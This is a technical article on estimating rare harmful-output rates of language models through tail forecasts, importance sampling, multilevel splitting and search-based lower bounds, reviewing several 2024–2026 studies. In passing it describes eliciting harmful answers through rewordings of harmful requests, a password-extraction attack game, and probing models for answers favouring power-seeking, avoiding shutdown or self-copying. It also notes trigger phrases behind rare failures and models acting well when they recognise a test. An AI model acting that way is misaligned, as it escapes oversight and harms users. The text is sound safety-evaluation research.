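Take a score whose chance of being above x is x^(−5), for any x above 1. Among the scores above u, the share that exceed the threshold by more than y is (1 + y/u)^(−5). If the scores instead lie evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1 − y/(1 − u), which falls in a straight line to zero at the highest possible score. For a normal distribution and a large u, it is close to the exponential curve e^(−uy). All three are cases of the generalized Pareto distribution:

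share of exceedances larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the size of a typical exceedance, and doubling it doubles every level the curve predicts. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large exceedances become rare. It is 0.2 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 in the third, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive shape gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, while a negative shape limits exceedances to at most σ/|ξ|.

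The generalized Pareto family keeps appearing because its exceedances over a higher threshold belong to the same family, with the same shape and a different scale. If the exceedances of some other distribution approach a stable pattern as the threshold rises, that pattern must also keep its form when the threshold rises further, and only generalized Pareto distributions do. The statistician James Pickands published this result in 1975. It holds only if a stable pattern exists, a condition that *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of ocean storms, includes in its summary of the theorem. Most continuous distributions in textbooks meet this condition, but the scores from a grader that gives only a few different marks don't, and a plain pass or fail leaves no tail to fit.

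### A worked forecast

Suppose 1% of outputs score above the threshold, and the evaluator has tested 10,000 outputs and so has 100 exceedances. The chance that a new output scores more than y above the threshold is 0.01 times the generalized Pareto share. Setting this equal to a target probability p and solving for y gives

y = (σ/ξ) [(0.01/p)^ξ − 1], or σ ln(0.01/p) when the shape is 0.

With a scale of 1, the predicted levels, in units above the threshold, are:

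| Share of outputs above the level | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 in a million | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.8 | 16.1 | 121 |

The three shapes are hard to distinguish from the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard large-sample formula for the standard error of the estimated shape, (1 + ξ)/√n, where ξ is the shape and n is the number of exceedances. For an estimate of 0 from 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. The one-in-a-million level could therefore be anywhere from 4.2 to 26.5 units above the threshold. The range widens quickly farther above the threshold because predicted levels are exponential in the shape (*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, 2019).

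In practice, the evaluator must also estimate the scale from the same 100 exceedances. Samples that give a high shape estimate tend to give a low scale estimate, so the two errors partly offset each other. By the usual approximation, the standard error of the one-in-a-million level is about 3.4 units when both parameters are estimated and 4.2 units when only the shape is estimated.

A safety report would more likely need the reverse forecast, the probability of exceeding a fixed level of harm. For a level 9.2 units above the threshold, the probability is one in a million with shape 0 and 54 in a million with shape 0.2. With shape −0.2, it is zero, because no score can be more than 5 units above the threshold. The interval from zero to 54 in a million is only about 0.005 percentage points wide, but the ratio between its ends is not finite because the lower end is zero.

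That is still more precise than counting. If none of the 10,000 outputs reached this level, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be 369 in a million, about seven times as high. The extra precision comes from assuming that the scores follow a single generalized Pareto curve from the threshold to the level of interest.

### Choosing the threshold and the score

The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, but an evaluator has to choose a particular threshold. If it is too low, the evaluator fits the curve to scores that don't yet follow the pattern, and the forecast is biased. If it is too high, few scores exceed it and the forecast is noisy.

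The bias can be large even for a well-behaved distribution. One in a million draws from a standard normal distribution is above 4.75. Suppose an evaluator with unlimited data fits an exponential curve, which is the correct shape in the limit, to the top 10% of draws. The forecast for the one-in-a-million level is then 6.7. Fitting the top 1% gives 5.45, which is closer, but the true chance of a draw above 5.45 is about one in 40 million. Both forecasts exaggerate the danger because the normal tail falls faster than an exponential one. If the tail fell more slowly than an exponential, the forecast would be too low.

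Zhou tested how these problems affect language models by having four small open models complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. A classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and a threshold at the 95th percentile, adding random noise to the inputs of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate was based on 100 exceedances, and the pilot passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference nearly disappeared, and the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two shapes requires at least 1,570 exceedances per model, or about 31,400 prompts at that threshold.

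Those shapes were also wrong because a toxicity probability can't exceed 1, while a positive shape implies a tail without an upper limit. For the model Mistral-Nemo, many of whose worst completions scored just under 1, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile changed the estimated shape from 1.21 to −1.01. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the four estimates at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails no longer appeared heavy.

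The threshold still mattered after the conversion. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, and Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to have reliably different shapes at the 97th percentile. No pair of models did at the other four. Someone who tried only the 97th percentile could have reported the difference without knowing that it depended on the threshold. Over a wider range of thresholds, each model's estimated shape varied with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, about as much as the sampling error from 100 exceedances. An interval that treats the threshold as fixed leaves out this variation. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) finds that relying on one threshold makes stated uncertainty poorly calibrated, and proposes choosing the threshold again on each resampled dataset so that the interval includes the uncertainty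 from that choice.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, apply extreme value theory to queries instead of outputs. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set and use the largest values to forecast the largest among many more queries. They begin by converting each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

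A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The score can take any value, so it avoids the upper limit that distorted the raw toxicity probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score at which the line predicts a share of 1/n, converted back to a probability.

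A straight line on this plot is an exponential tail, which is a generalized Pareto tail with shape 0 and scale −1/a. The method assumes this shape instead of estimating it, which removes the largest source of uncertainty in the worked forecast. Ten scores are too few to test the assumption well, because the standard error of a shape estimated from ten exceedances is about 0.32. Jones and colleagues defend the assumption partly by analogy with scaling laws, in which a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve during training. They also note that the maxima of many different distributions behave this way.

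Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has one above 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^(−4.5), or one in 32,000, and the worst in a million about 0.3%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries from the same distribution once each would almost certainly see no failures.

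For the main experiment, the researchers had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Sampling enough answers would have taken too much compute, so they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the true values.

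In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The baseline for both experiments was a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and extrapolates from that. The main measure was the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of the forecast, shown here as the equivalent factor:

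| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries that make a harmful keyword likely | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence across all queries | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer the likelier one | 11 | 12,500 |

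The errors in the first row look very different in percentage points. The average absolute errors were all below 2 points because the probabilities were small. The errors in the fourth row are small partly because many of the highest probabilities were already large during evaluation. The typical error rose to a factor of about 1.5 when no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability past 50%, the situation in which a developer would need a forecast.

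The baseline does badly on shares because it fits the middle of the distribution, where nearly all the data are. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries raised the baseline's typical error on harmful keywords from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000. The same increase reduced the typical error of the line through the highest scores, from a factor of about 105 to about 22 for the worst query. This improvement fits the theory, because the ten highest scores are the top 10% of a set of 100 but the top 1% of a set of 1,000.

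An average error may not show how often forecasts are usable. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so their errors were more often on the cautious side.

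Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test of whether sampled answers contain the key information, which is the outcome that matters more. They used 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku for each subject, with 100 to 500 answers per query, and forecast to at most 100 times as many queries as in the evaluation set. Forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst in the evaluation set. When the highest probability passed 50% only after the evaluation, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, a developer relying on the forecast would have wrongly expected no query to succeed more than half the time.

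The method was less helpful for deciding which of two models should generate attack queries on a fixed budget. It picked the better one in 63% of 223 comparisons, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

None of these forecasts has an uncertainty interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also forecast no further than about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, because checking a longer forecast would take millions of queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six factors of ten instead of two, and in the worked forecast the error from a slightly wrong shape grew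 with each factor.

### Predicting harm on new wordings

Angell and colleagues begin with a better measure of danger than the probability of one fixed sentence. They use targeted sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer to each query, as a grader judges it. To predict average harm on new queries, one can take the mean of these estimates. For the worst case, they ask how likely it is that at least one of n new queries has a chance of harm above some level τ. If F is the share of queries at or below τ, and the new queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the answer is

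1 − F^n.

This is the same calculation as for the chance of at least one failure in a day's traffic.

They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, 25 for each of 309 requests. The evaluation used 30% of the rewordings, and the other 70% stood in for deployment. They report that the predictions closely matched the outcomes at different levels of harm, but show this only in a plot, without error figures. They also say the estimates can predict average harm, but give no numbers.

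The test is easier than the phrase "unseen queries" suggests. If the rewordings were divided individually at random, as the description implies, about seven or eight versions of each request went into the evaluation set, and the chance that a given request had none there is about one in 7,500. The deployment set therefore contained new wordings of requests already represented in the evaluation set. Predicting failures on entirely different requests would be harder.

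Angell and colleagues introduce the method with extreme value theory, but they take F directly from the evaluation set instead of fitting a tail. F is therefore 1 above the highest estimate in that set, so the predicted risk of exceeding that estimate is zero for any number of new queries. Suppose none of about 2,300 evaluation queries has a chance of harm above 50%. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of all queries could still be above that level. The chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries is above it could then be anything from zero to 99.9%. The method can work well when the deployment set is only about twice the size of the evaluation set, as it was here, but a thousandfold increase would need extrapolation, which the method doesn't provide.

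Averages also depend on the worst queries. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. That rewording alone adds 1.1 percentage points to the average for the request, and a 30% evaluation sample has a 70% chance of leaving it out.

### A failure mode missing from the sample

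All these forecasts treat the worst failures as more extreme versions of milder ones. This is plausible when a model refuses a request by a narrow margin and some wordings reduce that margin further. It is much less plausible when the rare failure has its own cause, such as a phrase that triggers behaviour the model never otherwise shows. In that case, high scores on ordinary prompts provide no information about the rare failure.

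Suppose that, in the worked forecast, one input in 100,000 also triggers a separate failure that scores more than 20 units above the threshold. An evaluation of 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no such input. If it contains none, the 100 exceedances are the same as before, and the fitted curve with shape 0 gives a one in 49 billion chance of a score that high. Even with shape 0.2, the upper end of the interval, the chance is about one in 310,000, less than a third of the true rate.

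More data can make this worse at first. With 100,000 outputs and 1,000 exceedances, there is still a 37% chance that the separate failure hasn't appeared. If it hasn't, the interval for the shape is now much narrower, and the chance of such a score at its upper end is about one in 45 million. The evaluator is far more confident, but the true rate is still one in 100,000. The rule of three doesn't depend on any assumption about shared causes, and its limits of 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000 are both above the true rate. An evaluator who publishes a tail forecast should publish the count-based limit next to it, because the gap between them shows how much of the claim depends on the curve.

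*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this error for the method of Jones and colleagues. It divides the error into noise, curvature in the tail and the effect of rare kinds of input that the evaluation set happens to lack. Noise usually raises the forecast, because the highest score in a sample tends to be rarer than its rank suggests. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. Curvature can raise or lower the forecast, while missing kinds of input can only lower it.

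Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast that extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues generated the queries on each subject from a single set of instructions, so the queries probably resembled one another more than real users' prompts do, which would make their reported accuracy a best case.

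A change in the inputs after release has a similar effect. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to bring the two closer. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for more capable models. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect in a game where users try to extract a secret password from a model. When the evaluation prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. The two also prove that distributions can be almost identical by the usual measures and still have very different extremes once the number of queries is large enough. An overall resemblance between test prompts and real traffic is therefore weak evidence that the worst prompts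 in each are alike.

No forecasting formula can fix this if scores on common inputs are little help in predicting scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that its highest scores fall along the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecast afterwards, or simply training the model to be safer, reduced the error by less than a factor of 6. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning that changed the model very little reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

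The training repeatedly shows the model sets of inputs that include rare attacks and are as large as a simulated deployment. Developers can use it to make known kinds of failure easier to forecast from small samples, but it doesn't protect against kinds that never appear in the training inputs.

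## Can targeted sampling measure rare failures with fewer tests?

Evaluators can draw trials from a distribution in which failures are common, then correct the estimate for that choice. Statisticians in finance and manufacturing have long used such methods. They let evaluators observe failures, whereas a tail forecast extrapolates to failures that no one has observed. Wu and Hilton posed the problem for language models in 2024. They wanted to estimate the probability that, on a random input, a model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token.

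### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling draws n outputs from a second distribution, called the proposal. Write π(x) for the probability of an output x under the model being tested and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. The output's weight is the ratio

w = π(x)/q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures in the sample, divided by n. A failure that the proposal makes a thousand times as common therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some chance to every failing output that the model can produce.

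Suppose a model answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. A modified version answers it harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as before, so each one counts as 1/5,000 in the estimate. If 50 of 100 answers from the modified version are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 50/5,000 divided by 100, or one in 10,000. The number of harmful answers typically varies by about 5 between samples, which gives a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling from the original model would take about a million answers to reach the same relative error.

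The variance of the estimate is

(M − p²)/n,

where M is the average of w² over draws from the proposal, with non-failures counted as zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide this variance into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and let v be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. Then

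relative standard error = √((1 − r)/(rn) + v/(rn)).

The first term is large when failures are still rare under the proposal, and the second is large when the failures' weights are uneven. In the example, r is 0.5 and v is 0.

Both terms are zero if the proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives p exactly. But an evaluator would already have to know p to build this ideal proposal, so in practice researchers look for proposals that approximate it.

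Approximation is difficult for long outputs because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 100 tokens is 10% more likely under the proposal than under the original model, the answer's weight is about 1/14,000. Small differences in these ratios can therefore give similar answers very different weights.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Like Llama-3.1-8B, the other four models gave harmful answers to many more of the 313 requests when Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

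| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most predictable answer only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples it had given harmful answers to more.

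The last column is very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that this grader wrongly flags at most about two in 100,000 of that model's answers. It may make more mistakes on other models' answers, so some of the differences between models could come from the grader.

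Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate, with fewer samples, how often each request led to a harmful answer. For each model, they built a less safe version to sample from and blended it with the original to keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven. An automatic search chose the blend using 10% of the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. They say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

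They found a similar advantage for two milder failures, flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the failures were rarest.

The comparison can't show how accurate the method is for failure rates much below one in 10,000, because it used only 10,000 plain samples. A single harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with rates from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. When failures are very rare, the remaining requests are those where plain sampling happened to find a harmful answer and therefore overestimated the rate.

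Some of the published estimates are far below this range, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. An estimate that low could mean that harmful answers really are that rare, or that the proposal failed to produce the usual harmful answers. The high estimates are easier to trust because the researchers also drew plain samples for the rewordings with the highest estimated rates, and the results matched the estimates.

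### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

In May 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues applied targeted sampling to inputs instead of outputs. They were interested in "five nines" reliability, or 99.999% accuracy, which allows one failure in 100,000 trials. Without targeted sampling, measuring a failure rate that low with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million trials.

They tested three models on school maths problems in which only the numbers varied. Failures were concentrated on particular numbers. In one problem, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from a small set of values, such as those that required the model to multiply 35 by 43. Drawing failure-prone values more often reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156. A reduction that large would cut the 10 million trials to about 64,000.

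The largest reduction in trials must come from failures that were more tightly clustered than this. If the other 18% of failures were spread thinly over all the remaining values, no choice of proposal could reduce the number of trials by more than a factor of 5.6 (1/0.18). A 156-fold reduction would require at most 0.64% of failures to be spread this thinly. Kim and colleagues know of no reason to expect such clusters in advance. A maths problem with a few variable numbers is also much easier to search than the range of things people ask a chatbot.

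### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches rare failures in stages, so the evaluator does not need a proposal that already produces them. It does need a score that rises as a trial gets closer to failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₘ are increasing thresholds, and a score above Lₘ counts as a failure, then

p = P(above L₁) × P(above L₂, given above L₁) × … × P(above Lₘ, given above Lₘ₋₁).

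A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The evaluator draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and sets the first threshold at the lowest of those scores. The evaluator then makes small random changes to these 100 inputs to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. A further rule keeps the new inputs in the same proportions as the original distribution above that threshold. The lowest score among the top 100 of the resulting 1,000 inputs becomes the next threshold.

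Splitting with six levels takes 5,500 trials. If all the inputs were independent, each level would add 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) to the relative variance, and the relative standard error would be 23%. Plain sampling needs about 18.5 million trials for the same precision. The real error of splitting is larger because inputs derived from the same survivor resemble one another.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this scheme on models they could access only through prompts and responses. They studied two failures that waste computing power, extremely long answers and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000. After 3,700 trials, the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 3.4 in 10,000. By the same formula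 for independent inputs, plain sampling would need about 100,000 trials to match this precision, so the scheme reduced the number of trials by a factor of at most about 28. For GPT-5.4, the estimated chance was 1.3%, and 1,900 plain trials would have produced about 25 such answers anyway.

These rates apply to unusual prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that a random procedure selects using the vocabulary of a small language model. Replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

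### Searching inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently. Parulekar and Liu approached Wu and Hilton's problem by applying splitting to activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and output. The score measures how close the chosen token is to becoming the model's most likely next one. Activations can change in small steps, whereas changing one word can alter the score abruptly. In the rarest cases, importance sampling over the text often found no input that produced the chosen token, so its estimate was zero.

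Their method relies on a statistical description of the activations that ordinary inputs produce, which they fit to a sample. If that description is wrong in the tail, the estimate is biased no matter how many activations the evaluator draws. The strongest rival method instead assumes that each activation consists of two independent parts. It splits n activations into these parts and recombines them into n² artificial ones. The parts aren't actually independent, which explains why the method tends to overestimate.

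Yang and colleagues train the proposal by adjusting a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's token probabilities. In most of their 319 tests, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. This event has no particular safety meaning, but its probability can be checked independently. Adding up the original model's probability for the chosen token at each step, until the token appears, gives an accurate estimate of the event's probability, even from texts that never contain the token.

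In tests on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, targeted sampling needed about 1,100 texts for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. The 1,100 texts don't include the 38,400 used to train each proposal. When the researchers counted all the computation, the saving fell from a factor of about 84,000 to about 950.

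The method's advantage was much smaller when the event was three chosen tokens appearing in any order. It was about 11 times as efficient as plain sampling when the event had a probability of 3.7 in a million. It was nearly 150 times less efficient when the probability was 0.66%, because the evaluator would have seen the event often enough without training a proposal.

Training also needs a signal that shows which way to adjust the copy before it has produced any failures. The probability of the chosen token works well in these tests. For an agent that might delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a step necessary for the failure, such as issuing a delete command, as the signal. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless events, while one that is too narrow may leave some kinds of failure out of the proposal.

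The table compares these methods with the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues.

| Work | What varies | Access needed | Rarest probabilities | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Model weights | Checked to about 1 in 10,000 | Close to plain sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples |
| Parulekar and Liu, July 2026 | Inputs | Activations and output layer | 1 in a billion | Better than or nearly level with the strongest rival when over- and underestimates count equally |
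| Eshra and colleagues, September 2026 | Inputs | Prompts and responses | About 1 in 4,300 | Average of five runs within the 95% interval from plain sampling in all four comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues, September 2026 | Outputs | Model weights, with training | 1 in a billion | 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, using 128 samples after training |

The factor of 15 is an average over the 60 rarest GPT-2 events. Outside evaluators testing a closed model can use only the method of Eshra and colleagues, which has not measured events much rarer than a large plain sample could. The two methods that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion did so for particular tokens appearing in small models. None of the four methods has produced a verified estimate of a harmful behaviour with a probability of one in a million.

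### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

The entries in the last column are hard to compare because researchers score their estimates differently. A common score is the squared relative error, (p̂/p − 1)², where p̂ is the estimate and p is the true rate. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801. An estimate of zero scores 1, so a method that always returned zero would score better than one that was usually ten times too high.

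Yang and colleagues also found this score unreliable in practice. A few extreme overestimates can dominate the average, and a comparison with too few repetitions may miss them. They instead calculate the size of the error in powers of ten, |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error, and report the 95th percentile over many repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth.

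In the rule of Parulekar and Liu, the penalty is

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty for zero, and α sets the asymmetry. If ε is negligible, the penalties for tenfold errors compare as follows:

| α | Heavier penalty | Ratio of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overestimate | 100 |
| 1.5 | Neither | 1 |
| 2 | Underestimate | 4.8 |

For every value of α, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by giving an honest best estimate. Setting α to 0 gives half the ordinary squared error. Wu and Hilton used the rule with α = 2 and no ε, which gives an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that evaluators would not know these probabilities in practice.

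### Why the interval can be falsely narrow

Suppose the harmful answers in the earlier example come in two kinds. The model gives the first kind once in 100,000 attempts and the second kind nine times in 100,000, so the total rate is still one in 10,000. The modified version gives the first kind in half of its attempts but gives the second kind no more often than the original model does.

If an evaluator draws 1,000 answers from the modified version, there is a 91% chance that none is of the second kind. In that case, about 500 are of the first kind, each with a weight of 1/50,000, so the estimate is about one in 100,000. The calculated 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000 looks precise, but the true rate is ten times the estimate.

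If one answer of the second kind appears, its weight of 1 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, ten times the true rate. The estimate is still right on average. Its true standard error is three times the failure rate, but in the 91% of samples without an answer of the second kind, the calculated standard error is only about 3% of the estimate. The normal-approximation interval contains the true rate only about 9% of the time.

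A thousand plain trials would also usually miss both kinds of harmful answer, but the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, which is above the true rate. The evaluator would learn less than importance sampling appears to offer, but would not reach a false conclusion.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the actual ones. Applied to the failures in the example, it gives the full 500 when the second kind is missing. When one answer of the second kind appears, it drops to about 1. A low value is therefore a useful warning, but a high value doesn't show that the proposal covers every kind of failure. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust the penalty during training, and acknowledge this limit.

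Evaluators can also check the proposal by averaging the weights of all the draws, including the harmless ones. The average should be close to 1, because the weights convert the proposal's probabilities back into the original model's, which add up to 1. In the example, omitting the missing kind of failure lowers the expected average by only 0.00009, far less than the standard error of about 0.03 for 1,000 weights. The check can detect a proposal that misses much of the model's ordinary behaviour, but not one that misses only a rare failure.

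Repeating the calculation doesn't help much if the proposal stays the same. There is a 64% chance that five runs of 1,000 draws each would all miss the second kind of failure, and their estimates would then agree closely. Evaluators learn more by building several proposals in different ways, because a kind of failure that one proposal misses may be common under another. They can also include a known rare failure to see whether the method finds it, or compare the method's estimates with those from plain sampling when failures are common enough for plain sampling to measure.

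Another precaution is to draw some answers from the original model. If half the draws come from it, no weight can exceed 2, which prevents enormous overestimates. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at every token. With an equal blend, the maximum weight doubles with each token and passes 10³⁰ for a 100-token answer. A strict cap on the weights doesn't make it easier to find a failure that is missing from the sample, since the largest weight for a harmful answer in the example is only 1.

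Like a tail forecast, multilevel splitting can leave a kind of failure out of its estimate if the score gives no sign of it. This can happen even when every step has a conditional probability of about one in ten.

### A lower bound without sampling error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid false precision by adding up the probabilities of harmful answers that they have found. They treat the possible answers to a request as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a partial answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 has a probability of one in 10,000.

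The method counts every continuation of a harmful partial answer as harmful, so the search can add that partial answer's whole probability to the total and stop exploring the branch. The branches in the total do not overlap, and leaving others out can only make the total smaller, so the result is a lower bound on the failure rate. The bound has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample, and further searching can only raise it. The researchers use the model's activations to choose promising branches, and the bound remains valid even if those choices are poor, though it is less useful.

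For one request for dangerous information, the highest lower bound on Llama-3.2-3B's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 6 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens produced only about 73 answers, none of them harmful, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0 to 4.9%. With so few answers, a lower limit of zero is unsurprising. Together, the two results leave a range whose upper end is about 80,000 times its lower end.

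For a similar request to Phi-4, the highest bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. Even if all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages in 2025 had been that request, a failure rate equal to the bound would have produced one harmful answer about every 36 years. Such a bound proves that the harmful answer is possible but gives almost no evidence about whether it is a practical risk.

The bounds also depend on the grader and on how the model chooses its tokens. In three of the four experiments, the grader was a list of forbidden terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced the Llama bound from about 6 in 10 million to less than one in a quintillion.

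If a developer requires a failure rate below one in 10 million on that request, a lower bound of 6 in 10 million shows that the model doesn't meet the requirement. A lower bound of one in a billion wouldn't show that the model meets it, because the unexplored branches could contain more failures. The search can count every continuation of a harmful beginning as a failure, but it can't count every continuation of a harmless beginning as harmless. To prove by this method that the rate is below one in a million, the search would have to complete enough harmless answers to account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability. Each long answer has only a tiny probability, so this would usually take far more answers than any testing budget allows.

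## Which errors does the confidence interval leave out?

A confidence interval covers the variation between repetitions of a test but leaves out errors that would recur in every repetition. A grader that misjudges a certain kind of answer will misjudge it every time, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test will behave well in the next test too. When the draws are not independent, the interval also understates the variation between repetitions.

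### Trials that fail together

Prompts from one template, or questions about one passage, form a cluster. Suppose every cluster has m trials, each score has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. The total score of a cluster then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

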